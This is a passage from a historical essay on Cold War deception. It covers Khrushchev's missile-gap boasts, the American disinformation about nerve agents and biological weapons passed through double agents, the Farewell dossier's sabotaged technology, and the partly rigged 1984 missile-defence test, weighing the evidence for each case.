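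Corona, America's first series of photographic spy satellites, had its first successful mission that August. It produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report alone did not settle the matter, but photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes. Once analysts knew what such sites looked like, they could rule out many of the places they had suspected.

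The resulting estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. It concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50. Four days after the estimate appeared, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, published the main findings in the *Washington Post*.

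Khrushchev's boasts had now left him worse off than if he had kept quiet. During a new crisis over Berlin, American officials knew that his ICBMs posed only a limited threat to their nuclear forces, and the United States still had any missiles that the boasts had helped to justify.

Hiding Soviet weakness had also made it harder for Khrushchev to reach agreements. In 1955 he rejected Open Skies, Eisenhower's plan for each side to fly over the other's territory, because he feared the flights would reveal how weak his country was and invite an attack. He kept opposing inspections for the same reason. By 1963 several dozen newer ICBMs were in place, and his son recalls that Khrushchev thought everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them. He had little choice by then, because satellites like those that later helped monitor arms treaties were already passing overhead.

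### From exposure to Cuba

In May 1962, eight months after the September estimate, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that he wanted a real missile force to replace the one he had only claimed to have. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Medium-range missiles could hit the United States from Cuba. An unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes Khrushchev as saying in his memoirs that the missiles in Cuba would equalise "what the West likes to call 'the balance of power.'"

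Khrushchev's son disagrees, saying in *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (Khrushchev, 2002) that the missiles were meant to protect Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. The Soviet navy could not defend an island 7,000 miles away, so his father wanted something drastic enough to deter another attempt. The interviewee in Project Jukebox adds that fifty more missiles would have changed nothing when the United States had 159 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 24, and compares adding them to buying five lottery tickets instead of one.

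By those figures, however, the Cuban missiles would have roughly tripled the number that could reach the United States, a large change for a government worried about its ability to strike back. Moscow also sent 42,000 troops and several dozen short-range nuclear missiles, and these forces alone could have inflicted very heavy losses on an invader. The longer-range missiles therefore suggest a purpose beyond defending Cuba, though they could also have served as a stronger warning against attacking it.

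Both motives probably mattered. The exposure made the missile shortage harder for Khrushchev to tolerate, because he could no longer hide it with boasts. But the shortage itself came from his decision to wait for better missiles, and the exposure cannot explain why he cared about Cuba. The boasts therefore helped create the conditions for the crisis, but the evidence does not show that the crisis would have been avoided without them.

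### Would the United States have built as many anyway?

There is a good case that the alarm would have arisen without the boldest Soviet boasts, since it began before them. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American observers counted 28 long-range bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody confirmed this. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that people later blamed a Soviet deception for the scare. By 1956 the official forecast was 500 bombers within four or five years. When that forecast collapsed in 1957, Kaplan writes, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

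The timing also counts against the boasts as the main cause of the high American forecasts. In November 1957, analysts predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow rushed. Khrushchev announced serial production in January 1959, yet the next major forecast, in February 1960, delayed the date for 500 missiles to mid-1963 or later. If the boasts had been the main cause, the forecast should have risen. More likely, they slowed its fall by giving analysts and politicians a reason to discount the lack of evidence for the missiles.

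Much of the American reaction was to real developments. After the ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Sergei Khrushchev told a National Park Service interviewer that the Soviets had not expected the satellite to cause panic in America. RAND had already warned that American bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and the Navy was developing missile submarines, which would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

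The strongest evidence is that the United States kept building missiles after the boasts were exposed. Most of its Minuteman force arrived when officials already knew there was no gap. According to Gresham, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, had pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number built, so it did not need Khrushchev's boasts to want a large force.

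Khrushchev's boasts made it easier to win funding for American missiles. At Camp David in September 1959, Eisenhower told him that his own generals got extra money by warning of new Soviet weapons. Sergei Khrushchev, who recounts the conversation, says his father's statements helped the American military obtain funds. He also claims that the CIA must have known the truth about Soviet missile strength, but declassified records show that its analysts were still struggling to establish it in early 1961.

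Some of the urgency and political support behind the American build-up between 1959 and 1961 can reasonably be traced to the bluff, since CIA analysts were accepting the Soviet production claims and Eisenhower could not publicly refute them. Nobody can say how many missiles the bluff added, and the eventual force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles owes more to Sputnik, Soviet secrecy and the Air Force's ambitions. The direction of the effect is clearer. The bluff was meant to make the Americans cautious, but it gave those who wanted to build faster a better argument, much as the formal models would predict when the leader in a race overestimates its rival.

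## False secrets about chemical and biological weapons

Khrushchev exaggerated in public, where anyone could weigh his claims against his motives. In the same years, American intelligence gave Soviet spies secret documents that were partly false, hoping that Soviet weapons scientists would waste effort on them. The best-known cases involve nerve agents (poisons that attack the nervous system) and biological weapons (which spread disease). Some historians suspect that these deceptions encouraged Soviet work on both.

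### Sergeant Cassidy's documents

In 1959 the FBI, with the Army's permission, recruited a sergeant named Joseph Cassidy to pose as a traitor selling secrets to Soviet spies. The deception, called Operation Shocker, lasted more than two decades. Cassidy passed over 4,000 documents to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, which paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Much of this was ordinary counter-intelligence. The Kirkus review of *Cassidy's Run*, the journalist David Wise's book on the case, lists three purposes for the operation: to identify Soviet spies, to learn how they worked in the United States, and to keep them too busy to recruit real traitors. A secret Pentagon committee vetted everything Cassidy handed over. The operation achieved the first purpose. It exposed ten spies, according to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, though two FBI agents died.

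The deception about weapons was only part of the operation. Cassidy first gave the GRU material on an Army nuclear power plant, and later moved to Edgewood, the Army's nerve-gas arsenal in Maryland. Some of the documents he then passed on concerned a nerve agent that the Americans had concluded they could not make into a usable weapon. These documents mixed genuine and false information to misdirect the Soviet chemical programme. This was classic planted disinformation, because the GRU believed it had bought the secrets from a greedy sergeant.

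### How a dead end can attract real research

Nobody has shown publicly how much effort, if any, Soviet chemists wasted on the agent. Wise raises the worse possibility that the documents helped push them towards the Novichok agents, a family of extremely powerful nerve agents. Attackers used one of these in 2018 against a former GRU officer in Salisbury, England. Penguin Random House words the claim cautiously in its description of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), writing that the ploy "could have spurred Moscow" to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. To make the case firmer, historians would need a Soviet order or laboratory record that traced the work to Cassidy's papers. Kirkus Reviews finds Wise less convincing on the operation's place in the wider Cold War than on Cassidy himself.

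The suggestion is still plausible, because the Soviet military aimed to match American chemical weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, quotes Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser to the Soviet General Staff. Danilevich considered chemical weapons secondary once nuclear weapons existed, but said that his country "could not concede to the U.S. superiority in this field" and matched every American agent and means of delivery. A military with that policy would want to match an agent it had read about in stolen documents, whether or not the Americans could use it. However, the real American arsenal was large, so the same policy gave Soviet chemists plenty of reason to develop new nerve agents even without Cassidy.

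The trouble with a false lead of this type is that it has to look promising, since nobody spends years on a weapon that seems hopeless. According to a newsletter account reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Cassidy's false information was meant to make the Soviets believe that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme and to lead their chemists down a dead end. These aims conflict. The chemists might take the wrong path, but their superiors, alarmed by the size of the American effort, might give them more money and staff to follow it.

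The Americans also couldn't be certain that the path was a dead end, because they knew only that their own chemists had failed. Soviet chemists might solve the problem that had stopped the Americans, or find something better while trying. The deception therefore depended on rivals who were skilled enough to follow the documents but unable to get further than the Americans had.

The FBI could learn a little about its success from the questions Cassidy's GRU handlers asked, which showed what the Soviets wanted to find out and did not yet know. But the questions did not show what Soviet laboratories had found. If Soviet chemists had made a breakthrough, Cassidy probably would not have heard about it.

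### Telling Moscow that a cancelled programme continued

The biological deception began as a way to protect a real programme. The arms control scholar Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the FBI and the Army were misleading the Soviets about chemical and biological research from 1965. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives an example from a talk by Leitenberg. After Soviet observers watched an American test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to make the Soviets think that it had involved a different germ.

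On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. The FBI and the Army then continued the deception by sending word that the United States was secretly keeping the programme going. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, according to Leitenberg's slides for a University of Maryland (2013) book presentation. Polyakov was a GRU officer who secretly served the United States for nearly 25 years, according to the journalist Erin Blakemore.

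The purpose of this lie is unclear. The claim that the Americans were still making biological weapons gave Moscow a reason to make its own, whereas a false claim about which germ they had tested might have misdirected Soviet defences. Leitenberg calls the addition "incomprehensibly foolish", and Wellerstein calls it odd.

One explanation is that the people running the deception did not have to clear it with anyone responsible for arms control. Leitenberg says the other government agencies neither knew about it nor supervised it. A committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was supposed to oversee covert operations, but it did not cover all FBI work. In 1971 the FBI briefed a group at the State Department, and one participant saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council. The deception had ended by the middle of that year. By then, American diplomats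 were close to an agreement with Moscow on limiting nuclear weapons, and a treaty on biological weapons was also under discussion.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, dating from 1928. At the end of 1971 its leaders approved a massive expansion based on the new science of genetic engineering. A few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but made no provision for inspection.

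| Date | American actions | Soviet actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | The FBI and the Army begin the deception | The older programme continues |
| November 1969 | Nixon ends the offensive programme | – |
| After November 1969 | False messages describe a secret American programme | – |
| 1970 or early 1971 | – | A leading scientist reportedly urges Moscow to apply genetic engineering to weapons |
| Mid-1971 | The false messages stop | – |
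| End of 1971 | Destruction of weapons stocks is under way | Soviet leaders approve the expansion |
| April 1972 | The United States signs the Convention | The Soviet Union signs the Convention |

The expanded programme was the largest of its kind in history. It employed 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012). In his testimony, Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime and together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax over a residential area and killed at least 68 people.

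It remains unclear why Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. If Soviet leaders had expanded the programme mainly to answer a secret American one, they might have tried harder to build weapons that could hit America. They explored putting germs on long-range missiles but never completed the work.

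### Scientists who needed a weapon

Zilinskas attributes the expansion mainly to two people. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with friends in the Communist Party leadership. Soviet genetics was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories displaced real genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and thought the military was the best source. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that national defence required biological weapons based on the new techniques. He is credited with saying that the Committee would never fund ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agree that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential backer.

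The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought that biological weapons did not work well and that growing nuclear forces made them unnecessary. Smirnov could point to genetic engineering to answer the first complaint.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and the American deception is not among them. The old programme provided an institutional base, and the civilian biotechnology industry provided cover. Scientists lobbied for the new methods, the armed forces wanted any technology the West had, and the General Staff hoped for an advantage over the United States and China. Finally, the government expected to keep the programme secret.

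But some of these arguments depended on what Soviet officials believed about the United States. Ovchinnikov could warn that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new germs. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that Nixon had lied and had moved the American work into companies and universities. The GRU, the service the FBI had been deceiving, supported such arguments by routinely exaggerating American capabilities, which made it easier for generals to get money for their projects.

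### How much the lies mattered

*Polyakov's Run*, an article by the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the biological deception and raises the question of whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". According to the newsletter that Ramsay reprints, Garthoff told a conference at Princeton in March 2001 that an operation by the FBI and the Army may have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. The *Daily Telegraph* was less careful that month, with the headline "US blunder 'triggered global germ bomb race'".

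The deception and the Soviet expansion are both well established, but the link between them is an inference. The timing is consistent with a link, since the false messages stopped only months before Moscow approved the expansion. However, Ovchinnikov was lobbying in the same period for his own reasons, so the timing fits his influence equally well.

Leitenberg has looked for evidence that the American deception influenced the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and has found none. The American messages don't appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 or in the accounts he has seen of the original decision. None of his informants had heard of the deception. After interviewing former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior weapons scientists, he told Congress that it had not affected the decision.

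This is the best evidence against the link, but it has gaps. The Central Committee papers begin about fifteen years after the decision. The informants' ignorance proves little, because people who fall for a deception don't remember it as one. They might remember a report from a good source, if they saw it at all. Zilinskas notes that even managers in Biopreparat lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. He also reasons that senior officers with access to raw intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but that intelligence included Polyakov's messages.

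Leitenberg was less definite two years before his testimony. He and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). The two positions are compatible, since Soviet leaders could have decided to break the treaty for their own reasons and then made more anthrax because they thought the Americans were making it too.

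Soviet officials were also inclined to suspect the United States even without the American deception. Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons since 1949. Wellerstein reports that the Soviets assumed the Americans were violating the treaty because they would have done so themselves. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still doing the same work. According to the University of Maryland slides, the officers never presented any evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book, accordingly states that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. Leitenberg and Zilinskas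 still call it "a horrendous mistake".

So the lies probably did not create the Soviet programme, and it might have expanded greatly without them. Their most likely effect was to weaken the case against biological weapons inside the Ministry of Defence. Nixon's decision had let Soviet sceptics argue that the Americans had tried biological weapons and decided they were not worth having, but any official who believed the FBI's story could dismiss that argument. Khrushchev's boasts had similarly helped American advocates of more missiles.

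### Hiding a real halt

The false messages also concealed the American halt, which the United States should have wanted Moscow to believe in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a firm that stops gains little unless its rival can see that it has stopped. Nixon had announced the halt publicly, and his government let American and foreign reporters watch the destruction of the weapons. At the same time, two U.S. agencies were using spies trusted by Soviet intelligence to tell it that the halt was a sham, which made the public pledge easier to doubt.

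Cancelling the operation did not remove the false reports from Soviet files. Wellerstein asks who would believe a government that announced it had fabricated part of its rival's intelligence. Such a confession might also have exposed Polyakov, whose real intelligence was far more valuable to the Americans than the deception. Leitenberg's slides leave open whether the Americans sent a final message and what it could have contained.

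Soviet leaders were still repeating this belief nearly two decades later. In May 1990, after a defector had revealed the Soviet programme to the British, the party secretary for the defence industry described it in a memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev and added that the United States was doing the same. Gorbachev told Western leaders that his country had no such weapons, but that he had heard the Americans did. He may have been repeating a story from the Soviet military, whose officials habitually lied to him. The documents now public don't show whether any of this came from the messages of 1969 to 1971.

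## Flawed technology and a missile-defence deception plan in the 1980s

Sergeant Cassidy's documents could waste Soviet chemists' time but not damage their laboratories. In the 1980s American intelligence supplied Soviet spies with products designed to fail. The Pentagon also had a plan to make a failed missile-defence test look like a success. The flawed products went to people who were stealing, whereas a faked test could have misled the American Congress as well as Moscow.

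### The Soviet shopping list

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was building excellent rockets but struggling to turn laboratory results into reliable products, and its computers were more than a decade behind the West's. In 1970 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, gained a new unit, Directorate T, to collect foreign technology. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes how the unit's operating arm, Line X, exploited the period's friendlier relations with the West. About a third of the 100 members of a Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

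Gus Weiss worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. He had led the study behind President Nixon's 1974 ban on selling the most powerful computers to communist countries. Because the United States openly refused to sell these machines, Soviet engineers had to design their own with whatever Line X could steal, which made theft more valuable.

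In 1981 French intelligence gained a source inside Directorate T, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the stolen material. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents for the French, who code-named him Farewell. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about Vetrov that July and offered to share the documents.

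The documents showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Soviet planners had asked for. They also showed what it still lacked. Because the Soviets had written down what they wanted, American intelligence would not have to guess what they would believe, as deceivers usually must, and the Soviets would have less reason to suspect a product they had ordered themselves. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American intelligence supply the missing items in "improved" versions that would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

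### What Weiss says the flawed goods did

The CIA ran the operation abroad and the FBI handled it at home, with help from the Pentagon and from American companies. Weiss credits it with these effects:

- Altered computer chips found their way into Soviet military equipment.
- A gas pipeline received flawed turbines.
- Defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory.
- The Pentagon passed on misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.
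- The Soviet space shuttle followed a design that the American space agency, NASA, had rejected.

Weiss does not date these failures or estimate how much delay they caused. His notes cite a conversation with NASA's administrator and a book crediting Reagan's secret strategy with hastening the Soviet collapse, but no Soviet record of the damage. He also had a personal stake, since the operation was his idea. His account is good evidence that the United States supplied flawed goods, but much weaker evidence that these goods slowed Soviet technology.

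He writes that the Soviets never detected the programme, but that is hard to confirm, and the KGB had reason to be suspicious fairly soon. At about the time of Weiss's meeting with Casey, Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park. The investigation uncovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983. By then the KGB could work out that its enemies had seen the shopping list, even if it never found a faulty chip.

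Using the documents to expose Soviet spies was more ordinary than the deception and had a clearer result. Casey sent his deputy to warn NATO governments about Line X, and the warnings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Line X's work in Europe collapsed. This makes the deception harder to evaluate, because any later slowdown in Soviet technology could have come from the loss of the spies. The expulsions also hindered the deception, because they left fewer officers to carry flawed goods to Moscow.

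The affair also damaged trust between allies. Information about Vetrov's documents surfaced in France in 1985, and Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share what it learned. He dismissed the head of the French service. Weiss says the suspicion was mistaken.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

Weiss's article does not mention the most famous effect attributed to the operation, an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served on the NSC staff at the time, described it in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004). The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reports his account that Reagan approved the sabotage in January 1982, and that the explosion was caused by software for pumps, turbines and valves that its makers had programmed to fail after a delay. The Moscow Times' *Farewell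 Dossier Wrong in a Big Way* quotes Reed's description of the result as "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called this "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He said that there had been an explosion in the region, but that poor construction had caused it. A KGB veteran might well deny that the CIA had fooled his service, but he was also admitting to an explosion and to bad Soviet workmanship.

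No independent evidence supports Reed's account. *Cybercrime*, a book quoted on the question-and-answer page *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982?*, states that his memoir is the only public mention of the incident and he relied on a single document. Later retellings add no second witness. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) accepts the story and places the explosion around Halloween 1982, while other accounts put it in the summer. In *Story of Gus Weiss*, Schneier (2020) doubts that there was a massive explosion.

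The timing is also tight. Weiss made his proposal in January 1982. For the story to be true, American engineers would have had to alter the software, Soviet agents to acquire it, and Soviet engineers to install it and run it long enough for the fault to appear, all by the end of October at the latest. That is possible, especially if some of the work had already begun, but it is fast for an operation that depended on Soviet agents stealing the software. Weiss, writing eight years before Reed, claimed only faulty turbines, though he had every reason to mention such a success.

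The explosion is therefore unproven, and it should not count as evidence that this kind of deception works. If it happened as Reed says, it was far more dangerous than supplying a bad chip. An explosion can kill people who had no part in the theft. If Soviet leaders had traced it to the United States, they could have treated it as an attack, and Reed himself called the campaign "cold-eyed economic warfare".

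### Why it mattered that the victim was stealing

The flawed products were meant to reach only a party that was stealing. A government that bought its turbines openly or built its own would not receive them, so honest behaviour gave a rival some protection. There was no such protection against Khrushchev's boasts, which reached everyone who read a newspaper.

Weiss also told Casey that the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets were suspicious people, he reasoned, and would question and reject everything that Line X collected. A stolen design saves the thief the work of testing ideas, but much of that saving disappears if every part needs checking. The doubt would also fall mainly on stolen technology. A faulty chip does not make an arms treaty harder to believe, whereas the FBI's false messages about biological weapons had undermined a public pledge.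 Some people now use similar reasoning to propose giving altered outputs to those who copy a developer's AI models.

Another advantage of faulty parts over most deceptions of the period was that Soviet generals could not use a broken turbine as proof that the United States was pulling ahead. But the same programme also included misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence, which could have alarmed Moscow, as Cassidy's documents may have done.

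The argument that only thieves were at risk has two weaknesses. First, many of the people around the flawed goods had stolen nothing. Workers at a chemical plant, for example, do not know where its plans came from but are in danger if the process fails. Second, if it became known that American firms were helping to alter industrial products, lawful foreign customers could begin to doubt their own purchases.

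There is little sign that losing the ability to steal technology made the Soviet Union stronger by pushing it to put more effort into its own research. According to Weiss, Gorbachev's science adviser Roald Sagdeev wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer. The export ban, the loss of the spies and the country's own industrial problems all contributed to these failures, so they do not show how much the flawed chips mattered.

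### A plan to fake a missile hit

Until the 1980s, American missile-defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer accurately enough to strike an incoming missile. The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tested an interceptor designed to find its target with a heat-detecting infrared sensor and destroy it by collision. The Army launched targets from California and interceptors from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor missed in the first three tests. The SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office's *The first 'hit-to-kill' kinetic energy interceptor missile* describes the fourth test, in June 1984, as the first successful interception of its kind.

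Nine years later, the *New York Times*, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that the successful test had been rigged. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the four described a programme of "half-truths and lies" that was meant for the Soviets but also misled Congress. One scientist said, "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions". The sources said that Caspar Weinberger, then the defence secretary, had approved the deception, and that it had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures.

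Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny to the newspaper that he had given his approval, but he soon denied any fakery. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Les Aspin, President Clinton's defence secretary, had ordered an investigation. Army officials also denied rigging the test, but they admitted that others could have misconstrued some of their actions (Aviation Week, 1993).

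Defenders of the test had a good technical argument. One of the anonymous sources had said that a radio beacon on the target guided the interceptor to it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, the former Reagan official Frank Gaffney replied that the interceptor carried no receiver that could home in on a beacon. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, added that using radio would have required a different guidance system. Many engineers at the contractor, Lockheed, would have had to take part in the fakery, and the substitute system would have had to work perfectly the first time.

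On 9 September 1993 Aspin announced that the Pentagon had reported the 1984 result accurately. According to the *Defense Department Report, Thursday, September 9* (1993), he also acknowledged that American officials had tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about how well the system worked.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *Ballistic Missile Defense* in July 1994. The report rejects the most serious allegation but confirms that there was a deception plan.

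| Question | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Was there a plan to deceive Moscow? | Yes. It was meant to make near misses look like hits |
| When was it in force? | During the first two tests. The Pentagon dropped it before the third |
| Did it affect any result? | No |
| Was the fourth hit real? | Yes. The collision destroyed the target, and no explosive charge did |
| Did a beacon guide the interceptor? | No. Its own infrared sensor guided it |
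| Did officials make the fourth test easier? | Yes. They made the target easier for the sensor to detect |
| Did Congress know? | No. The Pentagon reported neither the plan nor the change to the target |

The plan was to put explosives aboard the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor only passed close by, and Soviet observers would think they had seen a hit. But the early interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone, according to the European Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994), so the plan never deceived Moscow about a result. Some of the equipment stayed on board in later tests, which may help explain why people who had worked on the project remembered the successful test as rigged.

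### Misleading one's own legislature

It would have been hard to fake a hit in a public missile test without fooling Americans too. Unless the Pentagon had privately told them the truth, members of Congress would have believed the same false result as Soviet analysts and might have approved funding because of it. One military officer told the *New York Times* that the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that others had used it improperly. GAO found no such misuse in the fourth test. Still, the plan was active during two tests without Congress knowing, and lawmakers avoided receiving a false report only because the interceptor performed so badly.

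Weinberger insisted that officials do not deceive Congress, or use deception where there is no reason to, and that Moscow already knew what the Americans were doing. His claim about Moscow fits poorly with GAO's finding that the Pentagon had prepared to mislead the Soviets. A rule against deceiving Congress is also hard to follow when Congress and Moscow are watching the same test.

The change to the target in the fourth test was less dramatic, but it may have mattered more to Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and it concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the result. An experiment can prove that a collision is possible without using a realistic warhead, but a legislator who did not know that the target had been made easier to detect could easily overestimate how close the Army was to a working defence.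 After three failures, continued funding depended heavily on the fourth test. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, remained convinced that the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception.

He had some grounds for suspecting a pattern. Aviation Week (1992) had reported an earlier GAO finding that top missile-defence officials publicly exaggerated the results of four of seven key flight experiments. The officials disputed most of the charges. If the charges were right, competition for money was enough to make officials exaggerate without any plan to fool an enemy, and a secret plan to do so would have given them another excuse.

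Aspin said that by 1993 a newer law required the Pentagon to notify Congress when it intended to spread false information about such tests to an adversary, and to give Congress the true results. This protects legislators' spending decisions better than the old arrangement did. But it leaves the public believing the false result, and legislators who know the truth may not be free to correct it.

### The case that Moscow overspent

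The tests mattered in Moscow because of a much larger programme of research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which Reagan announced in March 1983. It was later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed "Star Wars". The research was real, but SDI's supporters often exaggerated what it could soon achieve. The United States spent more than $30 billion on it before Aspin declared it over in 1993, and no shield of the kind Reagan had described ever went into service.

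Some historians and former officials believe the exaggeration worked by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not afford the contest. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI may have done the most to promote reform inside the Soviet Union. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, rejects the idea of a planned sting, but his *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* collects much of the best evidence that Soviet fear was real.

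Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev warned of "an arms race that is beyond our strength". His advisers had told him that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences, and that the Americans hoped to build a defence that would let through no more than one missile in a thousand. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. A Soviet general, Makhmut Gareev, later wrote that his country had spent tens of times more than the Americans on programmes in this field.

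In its most persuasive form, this argument holds that the prospect of spending a fortune on SDI countermeasures could have been enough to push Gorbachev towards reform and concessions, whether or not Moscow actually spent the money. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a related defence from 1993, in which two former directors of the SDI organisation set out the benefits of the $30 billion investment.

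### What the Soviet archive shows

The best evidence on the Soviet side comes from papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry. Podvig uses them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct what officials decided.

Soviet officials at first did very little in response to Reagan's missile-defence proposal. The commission that oversaw Soviet weapons production had about 20 meetings on its agenda for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the proposal. Scientists and officers under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov then studied lasers and similar weapons and concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

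The defence industry was keener. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one mainly for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and officials had not committed to deploying any of the systems, so the programmes may not have been the overreaction that SDI's admirers describe. The space programme included the Mir space station and ordinary communication satellites, probably because managers hoped that an anti-SDI label would make their funding more reliable.

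One example is Skif, a laser spacecraft that Soviet engineers began developing in 1976. In 1985 the leadership ordered them to fly a mock-up early. By 1987 Gorbachev's government saw the project as an obstacle to arms control and cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The launch went ahead that May, but a software error kept the mock-up from reaching orbit, and work on the project stopped within months.

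Soviet planners meanwhile found cheaper ways to respond. After Reykjavik, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting programmes included decoys, missiles that burned their fuel faster, and weapons to attack the satellites the shield would need. Most used proven technology. The changes to Soviet missiles remained contingency plans because the Americans never built the shield.

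Podvig concludes that neither SDI nor the Soviet response to it added much to the burden of Soviet military spending. The most expensive projects already existed, and most of the others never got past the planning stage. Gareev's comparison does not contradict this, because much of the Soviet laser work began in the 1970s, before Reagan's speech, and so cannot have been a reaction to it.

Podvig's evidence is stronger on budgets than on fear. Documents about weapons programmes may not record how Gorbachev felt about the future, and his warning before Reykjavik shows that he was worried. Weiss and Podvig also disagree about timing. Weiss writes that the Politburo concluded in 1987 that the Soviet economy could no longer compete, whereas Podvig finds that internal discussions did not focus on moving resources to the civilian economy until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

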